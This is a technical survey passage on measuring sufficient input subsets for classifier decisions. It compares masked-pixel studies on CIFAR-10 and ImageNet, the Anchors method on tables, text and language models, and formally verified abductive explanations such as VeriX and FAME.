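The accuracy depends on the network used to choose the pixels and hardly at all on the network being trained. ResNet20 is more accurate when trained on 5% of the pixels, chosen with ResNet18 (94.88%), than on whole images (92.52%). The choice of pixels can convey information about a better classifier's predictions, although removing 95% of an image can't add information about what is in it. ResNet18 falls from 95.17% to 92.53% when trained on pixels chosen with ResNet20, almost exactly matching ResNet20's accuracy on whole images.

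Carter and colleagues instead conclude from these numbers that the subsets contain a valid signal whatever the architecture. Another possibility is that the selection removes distracting pixels, which would help a weaker network even if the positions of the remaining pixels revealed nothing about the class. To test whether the positions alone are enough to classify the images, one could give every kept pixel the same colour and train a network on the result.

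On ImageNet the reply is weaker, because random pixels do nearly as well. An Inception v3 trained and tested on selected 10% subsets reached 71.4% accuracy, against 77.2% for whole images, but one trained and tested on random 10% subsets reached 64.5%. A random tenth of the pixels evidently preserves much of the information in a large photograph for a network trained on such input. The random subsets did better than the selected ones (85.4% against 83.7%) when a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses. This would make sense if the selected pixels mainly conveyed a single answer.

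None of this affects the measurement of baseline sufficiency itself. The original network does keep its decision on a small share of the pixels when the rest are set to the average colour. We don't yet know whether its decision on an ordinary, unmasked photograph depends on an equally small share.

### Fifteen newer classifiers

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, measured sufficient sets in 15 ImageNet classifiers from five families, the largest with about a billion parameters. They used ReX, a search tool that treats the network as a black box and estimates how far each pixel is causally responsible for the decision. It works as follows:

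1. Divide the image into four regions, mask them in every combination, and run the network on each result.
2. Give responsibility to the regions that appear in combinations where the top class stays the same. Split those regions into smaller ones and test them in the same way.
3. Repeat this 20 times from different random divisions and combine the results into a map with a value for each pixel.
4. Start from a fully masked image and restore pixels, the most responsible ones first, until the original class is on top again.

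ReX fixes its ranking before step 4, whereas backward selection reassesses the remaining features after every removal. Its criterion is also less strict, because the original class only has to remain the top prediction, at any confidence level. Masked pixels are set to 0 after the network's usual preprocessing.

Kelly and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 random images, half from the ImageNet validation set and half from the test set. The table gives the average share of the image for the three models in each family, along with their accuracy on only the validation images, because the test images have no public labels.

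| Family | Average size of the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0%, 6.5%, 8.1% | 88.0% to 89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4%, 6.6%, 7.0% | 89.0% to 89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9%, 10.3%, 15.6% | 87.2% to 90.0% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4%, 14.2%, 14.4% | 82.8% to 84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0%, 23.9%, 25.0% | 80.0% to 84.0% |

Different models also kept different pixels. Kelly and colleagues compared the pixels kept by the most accurate model of each family using the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no pixels. The average coefficients ranged from 0.14 to 0.30.

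*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) helps show whether low overlap comes from the networks or from a search that picks haphazardly among many sufficient sets for the same image. It uses a different search, which adjusts a mask by gradient descent, and repeats it with five random seeds on each of two networks. Overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was about 0.6 between seeds on the same network but only 0.13 between the two networks. With this search, at least, most of the disagreement comes from the networks.

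### Whether larger models need less

Kelly and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to need a smaller share of the pixels. Their two ConvNeXt-V2 Huge models need less than the Large one, and EVA Giant needs less than the two EVA-02 Large models. However, the two ViT Huge models need more (10.3% and 15.6%) than ViT Large (9.9%).

The results are also hard to compare between families because they are shares of the image, and the models take images of different sizes. Inception v3 needs 23.9% of 89,401 pixels, or about 21,400. If a ConvNeXt model takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, 5% is about 2,500 pixels, and Inception v3 needs more than eight times as many. If the ConvNeXt takes 512 by 512, 5% is about 13,100 pixels, and the ratio falls to 1.6. Shares are the better measure if a model needs a certain area of the scene, such as a dog's head, at any resolution, but the computation needed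 for a search over pixels depends on the number of pixels.

Training is another likely cause. The EVA and ConvNeXt-V2 models, which have the smallest sets, were pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of images, so they had practice with partly masked input. Kelly and colleagues suggest that set size indicates how well a model copes with such unusual images. If so, Inception's sets may be large because grey areas disrupt it more, rather than because it uses more of an intact photograph.

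Later results with the same tool also count against a simple effect of model size. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, ran ReX on ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin-T, which are all much smaller than the EVA and ConvNeXt-V2 models. The average set had 2,173 pixels, or about 4% of the image, which is less than for any of the 15 models in the earlier study. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because this average includes two image collections besides ImageNet and the tool may have changed between the studies, but the later results suggest that a small model can have small sets.

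Trędowicz and colleagues made the cleanest comparison available, testing two small networks against versions about three times as large, all at a resolution of 224 by 224. To preserve the probability of the predicted class, the small ViT needed 1.7% of the image and the larger one 1.5%, while the small ConvNeXt needed 1.2% and the larger one 1.0%. The larger networks needed less, as Kelly and colleagues would predict, but the difference is small and comes from only ten images. When the mask had to preserve the network's internal summary of the picture instead of one class probability, the larger ViT needed more than the small one (11.3% against 8.6%).

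### One network, two sizes

Both large studies include Inception v3, but their results differ by a factor of 2.6. Carter and colleagues, who required the confidence to stay at 90%, found a mean of 9.14% of pixels. Kelly and colleagues, who required only that the top class stay the same, found 23.9%. One would expect the opposite order, because any set of pixels that meets the first criterion also meets the second. For the same network, image and fill, the smallest set under the second criterion therefore can't be larger than the smallest under the first.

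The fill probably explains little of the gap, because both studies set masked pixels to 0 after preprocessing, which gives nearly the same grey unless the two versions of the network normalise images differently. The choice of images may explain more. Carter and colleagues included only images that the network classified with at least 90% confidence (23,080 of the 50,000 validation images), whereas Kelly and colleagues chose images at random. But if this explained the whole gap, and confident images needed 9.14% of their pixels in both studies, the other images would need about 37% on average just to keep the class on top.

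The search method is the most likely reason the two studies differ. Kelly and Chockler restored pixels in three different orders, keeping the networks, fill and criterion the same. The order from ReX gave sets of about 4% of the image, and the order from LIME gave about 14%. The order from Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from the network's internal layers, gave sets of 2,561 pixels (about 5% of the image) on ResNet50 and 30,465 pixels (about 61%) on Swin-T. Changing only the order can therefore change the result by more than the gap between the two studies.

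ReX did best in this comparison, which didn't include backward selection. ReX works with regions and gives neighbouring pixels similar values, whereas the gradient search can pick single pixels anywhere in the image. This probably helps it find smaller sets, including sets of scattered pixels that don't form a recognisable image. Both numbers are upper bounds, so the lower one is more informative for the images it covers.

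The weaker criterion also admits some unconvincing sets. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet50 classifies a photograph as a washbasin with 0.6 confidence. The sufficient set keeps "washbasin" in first place with only 0.04 confidence, because the other 999 classes score lower. In another example, the network correctly classifies a small set of pixels from a picture of a ladybird, but adding 20 more pixels from the picture changes the classification to newt.

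Kelly and Chockler therefore also looked for sets of pixels that meet three conditions: the set is sufficient, the rest of the image gets a different class, and the classifier is as confident on the set as on the whole image. Such a set took up about 53% of the image with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM. The choice of ranking made almost no difference here, though it had mattered a lot before.

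The 53% figure overstates how much of the image a decision needs, because matching the confidence exactly can mean adding pixels that lower it. For the washbasin image, a set of pixels that met the first two conditions gave a confidence of 0.757, and the search then had to add pixels until the confidence fell to 0.6. The final set covered 82% of the image.

### Misclassified images

The two large studies also found opposite results for misclassified images. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found significantly smaller sets of pixels for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, at every confidence threshold they tried. The same was true on a version of the test set with noise, blur and other damage. Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for misclassified images on ImageNet. After allowing for differences between models, the increase was 2.6 percentage points of the image,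 and in a smaller check on Caltech-256, it was 3.3.

The two criteria may account for much of this. ReX restores pixels until the original class scores higher than all the others. Misclassified images often have a close competing class, such as "television" for a picture labeled "home theater", so ReX may need more of the picture to put the original class first again. Carter and colleagues exclude images on which the network's confidence is below the threshold, so only confident errors remain, and a small misleading pattern could plausibly cause these.

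This explanation is incomplete. In the study by Carter and colleagues, the misclassified images still had lower confidence on average than the correctly classified ones, which should have made their sets larger. Carter and colleagues take their result as a sign that relying on small, meaningless patterns leads to mistakes. The studies also used different networks, images and search methods, so their disagreement will be hard to interpret until someone applies both criteria to the same network and images. The effect Kelly and colleagues found is small compared with the gap of about 20 points between the ConvNeXt and Inception models.

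Carter and colleagues made the sets larger in two ways. First, they averaged the outputs of several networks. Since a set that works for one network rarely works for another, the average needs enough pixels for several of them to reach the same decision. Second, they dropped a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, which lowered ResNet18's accuracy on normal images from 95.2% to 94.2% and raised it on damaged images from 75.1% to 80.4%. Feng and colleagues likewise changed the size of the sets by fine-tuning language models, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

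### Filling the gaps with something more natural

Grey is a convenient fill but an unnatural one, and the obvious remedy is to replace the missing pixels with something closer to a real photograph. The search by Trędowicz and colleagues does this. It gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1 and builds a mixed image $\tilde x$, in which pixels with low weight come mostly from a heavily blurred copy of the same photograph, and partly from a distorted and recoloured copy. It then adjusts the weights to minimise

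$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(\tilde x) - g(x) \rVert^2\right] + \lambda \alpha,$$

where $g$ is the output to preserve, for example the probability of one class, and $\alpha$ is the share of the image that the mask may keep. The average is over small random changes to the mixed image, such as shifts and changes of colour. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping more pixels.

This search produced the figures of 1.0% to 1.7% for a class probability, the lowest for any ImageNet network here. However, the 1.7% was enough together with a blurred copy of the whole picture, which still shows its layout and colours. This is a weaker result than being enough alone. When Trędowicz and colleagues replaced the blurred fill with plain grey, the mean probability of the class on ten images fell from 0.93 to 0.68. The probability fell from 0.93 to 0.34 for a picture of a spaniel and from 1.00 to 0.26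 for one of a coucal (a bird).

A larger test used another fill, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. With the best 10% of the pixels kept, the mean probability of the class was 74.2% for one medium-sized vision transformer and 76.3% for another. With 20% kept, it was 80.2% and 83.2%, about the same as on the whole images. These averages don't give the share of images on which the decision stayed the same.

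On the small ViT, 10% of the pixels gave a mean probability of 58.8% when the search chose them and 51.6% in a control that chose them at random. On a small ConvNeXt, the figures were 67.7% and 43.9%. Random pixels do so well because they are scattered evenly, so the fill can reconstruct much of the picture from them. But with the constant fill that Carter and colleagues used, a pre-trained Inception v3 classified fewer than 1% of images correctly from a random 10% of their pixels.

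Pixel sets also transfer better between networks with this fill. The pixels chosen for the small ViT gave a mean probability of 53.6% on the small ConvNeXt, slightly below the 58.8% on the ViT itself. On CIFAR-10 with a constant fill, moving a set to another network lowered accuracy by about 65 points. Part of the improvement must come from the reconstruction, since random pixels gave 43.9% on the same ConvNeXt.

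Filling the removed pixels with a constant colour removes their information but produces images unlike any photograph, while a natural fill produces more normal images by bringing some of that information back. A size measured with a natural fill therefore reflects both the kept pixels and the fill, and can't be compared directly with one measured on grey.

All of these measurements are on image classifiers and similar image networks of up to about a billion parameters. Trędowicz and colleagues leave models that combine images with text to future work. Such models usually turn an image into a sequence of tokens, and developers can make them faster by discarding some of these tokens. If a model discards tokens only after the first few layers, the remaining tokens may already contain information from the discarded ones, so the share of tokens that the model can lose does not show the size of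 a sufficient set.

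## Anchors: sets that keep the decision with high probability

A fixed fill such as grey tests the model on only one altered input. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a popular method that tests it on many. The method fixes a few features, repeatedly fills in the others at random, and accepts the fixed features if the model nearly always makes the same decision. An accepted set, called an anchor, has probabilistic sufficiency, as estimated from the samples. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any classifier.

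### The rule and the samples

An anchor is a rule $A$, a list of conditions that the input $x$ meets. For a film review, the rule could be that the text contains "not" and "bad". In a table of personal data, a condition can also be a range, such as an age above 28 and at most 37, so an anchor doesn't always fix a feature to a single value.

Two numbers describe a rule, and both depend on the distribution of the altered inputs. Precision, written $\text{prec}(A)$, is the chance that the model repeats its decision when the rule holds, which is the probability in the definition of probabilistic sufficiency. Coverage is the chance that the rule holds at all. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least $\tau$, which they set to 0.95. Adding a condition cannot raise coverage, so this favours short rules, but a rule with one rare condition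 can still cover less than a rule with three common ones. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of the method, looked for the shortest rule instead. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) notes that the official software for text also looks for the shortest rule by default, because coverage can take a lot of computation.

The way Ribeiro and colleagues fill in the other features depends on the type of data:

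- In a table, they keep the conditions in the rule and take the rest of the row, as a whole, from the validation data.
- In a text, they replace words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, preferring words with a similar meaning.
- In an image, they divide the picture into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), keep the ones in the rule and lay another image over the rest.

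### Growing a rule from samples

Backward selection starts with every feature and removes them, whereas Anchors starts with none and adds them:

1. Start with the empty rule, which every input meets.
2. Extend each current rule by one more condition, in every possible way. Discard any extension that covers no more than the best anchor so far.
3. Estimate the precision of the remaining extensions and keep the ten best.
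4. If one of the ten reaches the required precision and covers more than the best anchor so far, it becomes the new best anchor.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there is nothing left to extend.

Keeping ten rules at a time makes this a beam search, like the one in input reduction. It still doesn't guarantee the shortest rule, because two words that help only as a pair may both drop out in the first round if ten other words look better.

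Step 3 takes most of the computation, because each sample requires a run of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines with unknown odds in few plays. Each candidate rule is a machine, and it pays out when the model repeats its decision on a sample. Their algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision. To find a single best rule, it repeatedly samples from the rule with the highest estimate and from the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops when the leader's lower limit is no more than 0.1 below the rival's upper limit. The version for the beam picks ten rules in a similar way. Clearly bad rules therefore get few samples.

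Before accepting a rule, the method keeps sampling until the whole confidence interval is above or below $\tau$. This can take far more samples than the ranking does if the true precision is close to $\tau$.

### One row, from the empty rule to an anchor

Izza and colleagues use a small decision tree as a running example. Features 1 and 2 take values from 1 to 4, and feature 3 is 1 or 2. The tree outputs "yes" if exactly one of the first two features equals 1, or if neither equals 1 and feature 3 is 2. The row to explain is $(4, 4, 2)$, which gets a "yes". All 32 possible rows are equally likely in the samples.

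| Features fixed | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21/32 (0.66) | 1 |
| 1 | 5/8 (0.63) | 1/4 |
| 2 | 5/8 (0.63) | 1/4 |
| 3 | 15/16 (0.94) | 1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 (0.50) | 1/16 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1/8 |

With a required precision of 0.95, the empty rule fails, and so do the three single-feature rules. The beam can hold all three, so the second round tests all three pairs of features. Two pairs pass with equal coverage, and the search returns one of them.

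When Izza and colleagues set the required probability to 0.93, feature 3 is enough by itself. Lowering the requirement by two percentage points halves the rule's length and quadruples its coverage. Sampling would probably separate feature 3 from the other two within a few dozen draws. But confirming that its precision of 0.9375 is above 0.93 would take roughly 2,800 draws, even by a simple normal approximation.

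### Results on tables

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three models on datasets of incomes (adult), re-arrests after prison (rcdv) and loans (lending). They measured precision and coverage on real test rows instead of altered ones. Each table cell gives the average precision, then the average coverage.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | 400 boosted trees | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 95.6%, 10.7% | 96.2%, 9.7% | 95.6%, 7.6% |
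| rcdv | 95.8%, 6.8% | 94.8%, 4.8% | 93.4%, 1.1% |
| lending | 99.7%, 28.6% | 99.3%, 28.4% | 96.7%, 16.6% |

They give no average lengths for these nine combinations. The neural network's anchors have the lowest coverage on every dataset. They may be longer, but rarer conditions would also lower coverage. In a separate study with 26 students, which used two of the datasets and two pictures, the anchors had one to five conditions. Anchors can be much longer near a decision boundary. The model put one person in the income data in the high-income class with a probability of only 0.57, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of the 12 features.

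*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) does report explanation lengths, on seven datasets with up to 500 rows each. It compares anchors with the smallest sets an exact solver can find among the features the tree tests for each row. The solver treats every possible value of a feature outside the set as equally likely. Anchors ran twice with a required precision of 0.95, once with samples from the real data and once with uniformly random values. The percentage in brackets is the anchors' actual precision under uniformly random values.

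| Dataset | Exact, probability 1 | Exact, 0.95 | Exact, 0.90 | Anchors, real data | Anchors, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 7.0 (77%) | 10.0 (94%) |
| dermatology | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.8 (33%) | 13.1 (87%) |
| kr-vs-kp | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 7.9 (69%) | 3.6 (97%) |
| letter | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 13.2 (71%) | 13.7 (66%) |
| soybean | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 8.6 (34%) | 19.2 (75%) |
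| spambase | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 6.3 (63%) | 28.0 (65%) |
| texture | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 16.5 (32%) | 17.5 (32%) |

Lowering the required probability shrinks the smallest set much more on some datasets than on others. When the requirement drops from 1 to 0.90, the set goes from 7.4 features to 2.4 on spambase, a junk mail dataset, but only from 8.2 to 7.7 on the letter data.

The sampling distribution can matter more. On the dermatology dataset, anchors found with samples from the real data have 4.8 features on average, but when the other features take uniformly random values, the tree repeats its decision only 33% of the time. Anchors found with uniform samples average 13.1 features. Even these anchors reach an average precision of 95% on only one dataset, kr-vs-kp (chess endgames), so the distribution isn't the only cause of low precision.

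Much of the extra length comes from the search. Depending on the dataset and the sampling, 17% to 86% of the features in an anchor are ones the tree never tests for that row. This is strong evidence that an anchor can be far longer than the shortest possible one, at least on trees.

### Which words an anchor picks

For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues give individual examples without averages. The words "not bad" anchor a positive prediction for "This movie is not bad". For the question "What animal is featured in this picture?", the word "What" anchors the answer "dog", and the model gives the same answer to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?". Feng and colleagues also found very short questions that keep a model's answer on this task.

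Lopardo and colleagues analysed the official text software mathematically. Its default sampling differs from the published description. In effect, it replaces each word outside the anchor with a meaningless placeholder, independently and with probability one half. About half of the other words remain in a typical sample, so an anchor of four words is enough only together with a random half of the rest.

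Oddly, this means that repeating a word can remove it from the anchor. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". The anchor for "Food is very good!" is both words. If the review contains "very" five times, however, at least one remains in 31 of 32 samples, or 97%. This is above the 95% threshold, so "good" alone is enough. With four occurrences the figure is 15/16, or 94%, and both words stay in the anchor.

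Their main result is about linear classifiers, which add up a score for the words in a text. Let $m_j$ be the number of times word $j$ occurs, $a_j$ the number of those occurrences in the anchor, and $w_j$ the word's weight (its coefficient times a factor that is larger for rare words). The classifier says "positive" if $\lambda_0 + \sum_j w_j m_j > 0$. In a long text,

$$\text{prec}(A) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\lambda_0 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j (m_j + a_j)}{\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 (m_j - a_j)}}\right),$$

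where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the average score after the coin flips, and the denominator is its standard deviation. Under mild conditions, the best anchor takes the words with the largest positive weights, in order, until the precision is high enough.

The anchor's length therefore depends on how much evidence the classifier can lose without changing its decision. If half of the words still give a clearly positive score, one word or almost any other short anchor is enough. If the score is barely positive, the anchor has to include most of the important words. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this by lowering $\lambda_0$ step by step, which made the anchors longer.

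They also trained small neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers on three sets of reviews, and ranked the words by the network's gradient times the same rarity factor. They then compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words. The overlap, measured as shared words divided by all words in either set, averaged 0.45 to 0.76 and was mostly higher for less confident predictions. When a network is very confident, many short anchors qualify and the software picks one more or less at random, so the particular words mean little.

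### Why anchors can be short

The formula also shows how an anchor's length depends on the required probability. Take a review of $n$ different words, all equally positive, and a classifier that again uses the majority rule, predicting "positive" as long as more than half the words remain. With $k$ words in the anchor, the formula reduces to $\Phi(k / \sqrt{n-k})$. The numbers for 21 words below are exact, and those for 1,001 words come from the formula, except in the last row.

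| Required probability | Anchor length, 21 words | Anchor length, 1,001 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 71 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 94 |
| 1 | 11 | 501 |

In the long review, 5% of the words are enough to keep the decision with probability 0.95, but keeping it with certainty requires half. Most of that increase comes between 0.999 and 1, which adds more than 400 words. For probabilities below 1, the anchor's length grows roughly with the square root of $n$, because random losses mostly cancel out in a long text. A small anchor therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the other words, since a model that weighs every word equally can also have one.

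The chance of losing each free word matters just as much. If that chance were one in four for the 21-word review, the decision would stay the same in 99% of samples with no anchor. If it were three in four, a precision of 0.95 would require an anchor of ten words instead of seven.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that anchors are informative about decision trees of unlimited depth when their precision is exactly 1, but not when it is any lower. Such trees can have any number of tiny leaves, so the exceptions to an anchor's rule could lie almost anywhere. If the trees' depth is limited, anchors with a precision below 1 are informative too. Deep networks are not trees, but a very flexible model might have the same problem.

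### The objection from unnatural text

Altered texts, like masked photographs, can differ from the training data, and Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that sentences full of placeholders can fool a classifier. The original method substitutes random words, which keeps the grammar mostly intact but still produces nonsensical questions, such as ones about toenails in flowcharts. Ribeiro and colleagues call their image samples "quite unrealistic".

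The usual reply is to sample from a model trained on real data. The official text software can use BERT, an early language model, to suggest replacement words that fit the context. *GANchors* (2019) uses a generative model in a similar way for images. On 50 short restaurant reviews and the three-layer network, Lopardo and colleagues found that BERT made the method ten times slower and the anchors longer, but the words it picked followed the same pattern as before. The anchors are probably longer because BERT can replace "great" with "terrible", which counts against the decision, whereas a placeholder only removes evidence for it. If so, the default sampling gives shorter anchors than realistic text would. As with natural fills for images, however, the length then depends partly on the replacements used.

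### Anchors on language models

In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) ran the method on Llama 3 8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. The model classified short film comments as positive or negative, and anchors had to reach a precision of 0.95. The average anchor had 4.34 words and a coverage of 0.10. If a comment has about 20 words, the average anchor is a little over a fifth of the text. This share is far larger than the 3.9% for beer reviews, but the number of words is similar.

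By the definition Yu and colleagues give, their settings require only a 40% chance that an anchor really reaches 0.95, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues require a 95% chance in the original method. Yu and colleagues' anchors would probably be longer under a stricter check.

Yu and colleagues cut the average time per explanation from 513 seconds to 59 by storing unfinished rules from earlier comments and adapting them to similar new comments. The average length rose to 5.39 words, with nearly the same precision. The model, the comments and the requirement were the same, so the extra word came from the search.

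They also tested Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, but reported only coverage, not anchor lengths. With the standard method, coverage was 0.17 on film-review sentences and 0.50 on sorting news articles by topic. Under fair coin flips, a rule with $k$ words covers about $2^{-k}$ of the samples, so 0.50 would suggest anchors of about one word for news. This is only a rough guide, because the same conversion gives 0.05 for Llama's 4.34 words, half the measured value. Still, it would make sense for news topics to need fewer words than opinions, since many words in a football article point to sport.

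Both models date from 2024, and there seem to be no comparable figures for today's strongest models. The tasks are also simple classifications of short texts, where a few words are usually enough to determine the answer.

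## Sets that keep the decision whatever the rest contains

An anchor with a precision of 0.95 keeps the decision for 19 out of 20 altered inputs, whereas a worst-case sufficient set keeps it for every altered input within its range. Researchers who compute such sets for neural networks usually call them abductive explanations, and most of the sizes they have measured come from small image classifiers.

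For images, the range is usually set by a limit $\epsilon$ on how much each free pixel (each pixel outside the set $S$) may change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\epsilon = 0.05$ lets a free pixel become lighter or darker by up to 5% of the scale. Recent work such as *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) and *Slice and Explain* (2026) still uses the strictest version, in which a free feature can take any value in its full range. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) also covers networks that output a number instead of a class, including one that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. For these networks, the decision counts as kept if the output changes by no more than a small fixed amount.

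### One question per feature

Samples can't establish worst-case sufficiency, because there are infinitely many ways to change the free pixels. The usual tool is a verifier, a program that analyses all inputs in a range at once. It either proves that none of them changes the decision or returns a counterexample. VeriX uses it like this:

1. Start with every feature fixed, and choose an order.
2. Free the next feature along with all those freed so far, and run the verifier.
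3. If the verifier proves that the decision can't change, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it for good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had its turn.

Wu, Wu and Barrett illustrate this with nine features. The verifier checks in order whether each feature can be freed and finds counterexamples only for 4, 5 and 8, so those three form the sufficient set. The set is irreducible because a feature that cannot be freed on its turn could not be freed later either, when more features are free.

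The procedure queries the verifier $n$ times for $n$ features, while backward selection runs the model $n(n+1)/2$ times. But a query can take far longer than a run of the model. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster successor, VeriX+, which tries to free half of the remaining pixels at once and splits that half only if the attempt fails. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, this cut the average time per image from 399 seconds to 46 and left the sets unchanged.

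The order in which a method tries to free features affects the size of the set it finds. VeriX starts with the pixels that change the network's confidence least when it deletes or inverts them one at a time. On MNIST, this gave sets of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. VeriX+ instead lets each pixel move by $\epsilon$ on its own, computes a guaranteed lower bound on the score of the predicted class, and starts with the pixels that have the highest bounds. On a network that classifies traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, this order reduced the average set from 529 pixels to 334.

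The size of the set also depends on the verifier. Some verifiers are fast but often can't determine whether a pixel can be dropped, so the procedure has to keep it. The resulting set is still sufficient, but it may not be irreducible. When Wu, Wu and Barrett switched to such a verifier, their average set on MNIST grew from 181 pixels to 331. A measured worst-case size is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient set, because the greedy order can miss smaller sets and the verifier can leave removable pixels in place.

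### How the size depends on the range

A set that is sufficient for a wide range is also sufficient for any narrower range inside it, so the smallest sufficient set can only stay the same size or grow as the range widens. An example is the model that outputs 1 when five real numbers add up to at least 2.5. At the input $(1,1,1,1,1)$, if $m$ features can each vary by up to $\epsilon$, the sum can fall to $5 - m\epsilon$.

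| $\epsilon$ | Most features that can be free | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |

Depending on $\epsilon$, the sufficient set for this one input can contain anything from none of the features to all of them. Wu, Wu and Barrett show a similar effect on an MNIST image of a 0. As they lowered $\epsilon$ from 100% to 5%, more and more pixels became free, and at 1% all of them were. The empty set is sufficient at 1%, which only means that the network's decision on this image is robust to changes of that size.

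In text, a sufficient set may have to include every word, even when the embeddings of words outside the set can vary only within a narrow range. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, let the embedding of each word outside the set move by up to $\epsilon$ and looked for the smallest sufficient set. For the ten-word review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", that set was the entire review at $\epsilon = 0.1$. They prefer to base the range on real words, by taking the $k$ words with the closest embeddings to each word outside the set and allowing every point in the smallest box that contains them. Most points in the box still don't correspond to any word.

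Small changes can matter this much because a worst-case fill makes them all push in the same direction. Suppose the predicted class leads its nearest competitor by a margin $M$, and the margin changes linearly with the pixels, with weight $w_i$ for pixel $i$. The free pixels can then lower the margin by at most

$$\epsilon \sum_{i \notin S} |w_i|,$$

and $S$ is sufficient if this is less than $M$. With 1,000 pixels of weight 1, a margin of just over 5 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, at most 500 pixels can be free, so the smallest sufficient set has 500. If the pixels moved at random instead, their effects would mostly cancel, like the random losses in a long review, and the decision would almost never change, even with every pixel free.

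*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same sum to real networks, which aren't linear. It computes linear bounds on the network's outputs that hold over the whole range, then frees as many pixels as the bounds allow for every competing class. Freeing many pixels at once would be unsafe if each had only been tested separately, because two pixels that are harmless alone can change the decision together. The method then computes tighter bounds for a range in which only a few more pixels may move, and repeats the step. Boumazouza and colleagues write that the size of the set is "inversely related" to $\epsilon$, but their reason, that a wider range makes the bounds looser, implies that the set grows with $\epsilon$.

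### Sizes on small image networks

The table gives the average number of pixels in the set and the average time per image. The MNIST images have 784 pixels and the others 1,024. The first two columns of results come from Wu, Li and colleagues. The last two come from Boumazouza and colleagues, who used another computer to rerun VeriX+ and then to run it combined with their own method.

| Network | $\epsilon$ | VeriX | VeriX+ | VeriX+, rerun | FAME with VeriX+ |
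|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 5% | 187 (92 s) | 180 (28 s) | 280 (14 s) | 224 (14 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 5% | 106 (439 s) | 101 (42 s) | 160 (57 s) | 114 (34 s) |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 1% | 529 (615 s) | 334 (150 s) | 313 (56 s) | 333 (9 s) |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 1% | 569 (1,898 s) | 356 (251 s) | 338 (185 s) | 322 (138 s) |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1% | 589 (438 s) | 466 (239 s) | – | – |
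| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1% | 665 (1,617 s) | 554 (371 s) | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, more than half of the pixels must stay fixed to guarantee the convolutional network's decision, even though the others can change by only 1%. Carter and colleagues, also using CIFAR-10, found that about 25 pixels were enough for other networks when all the rest were set to average grey. The comparison is rough because their networks were more accurate and much larger. Still, their pixels had to keep the decision with only one fill, whereas these sets must keep it under every pattern of small changes.

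Boumazouza and colleagues used the same networks and values of $\epsilon$ as the VeriX+ study, but their rerun gave 280 pixels where Wu, Li and colleagues had found 180. The reason is unclear. Boumazouza and colleagues also describe their sets as consistently smaller than those from VeriX+, but on the fully connected GTSRB network the combined method gave larger sets (333 pixels against 313), though it was six times faster.

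All these averages leave out images on which the network is already robust, where the set would be empty. This makes a large difference for networks trained to resist adversarial changes. Wu, Li and colleagues trained a second fully connected MNIST network this way, and its accuracy was one percentage point lower than the ordinary network's. It was robust on 52% of the images it classified correctly, against 4% for the ordinary network. On the rest, its sets averaged 128 pixels, against 177. Counting the robust images as sets of size zero would lower these averages to about 61 and 170.

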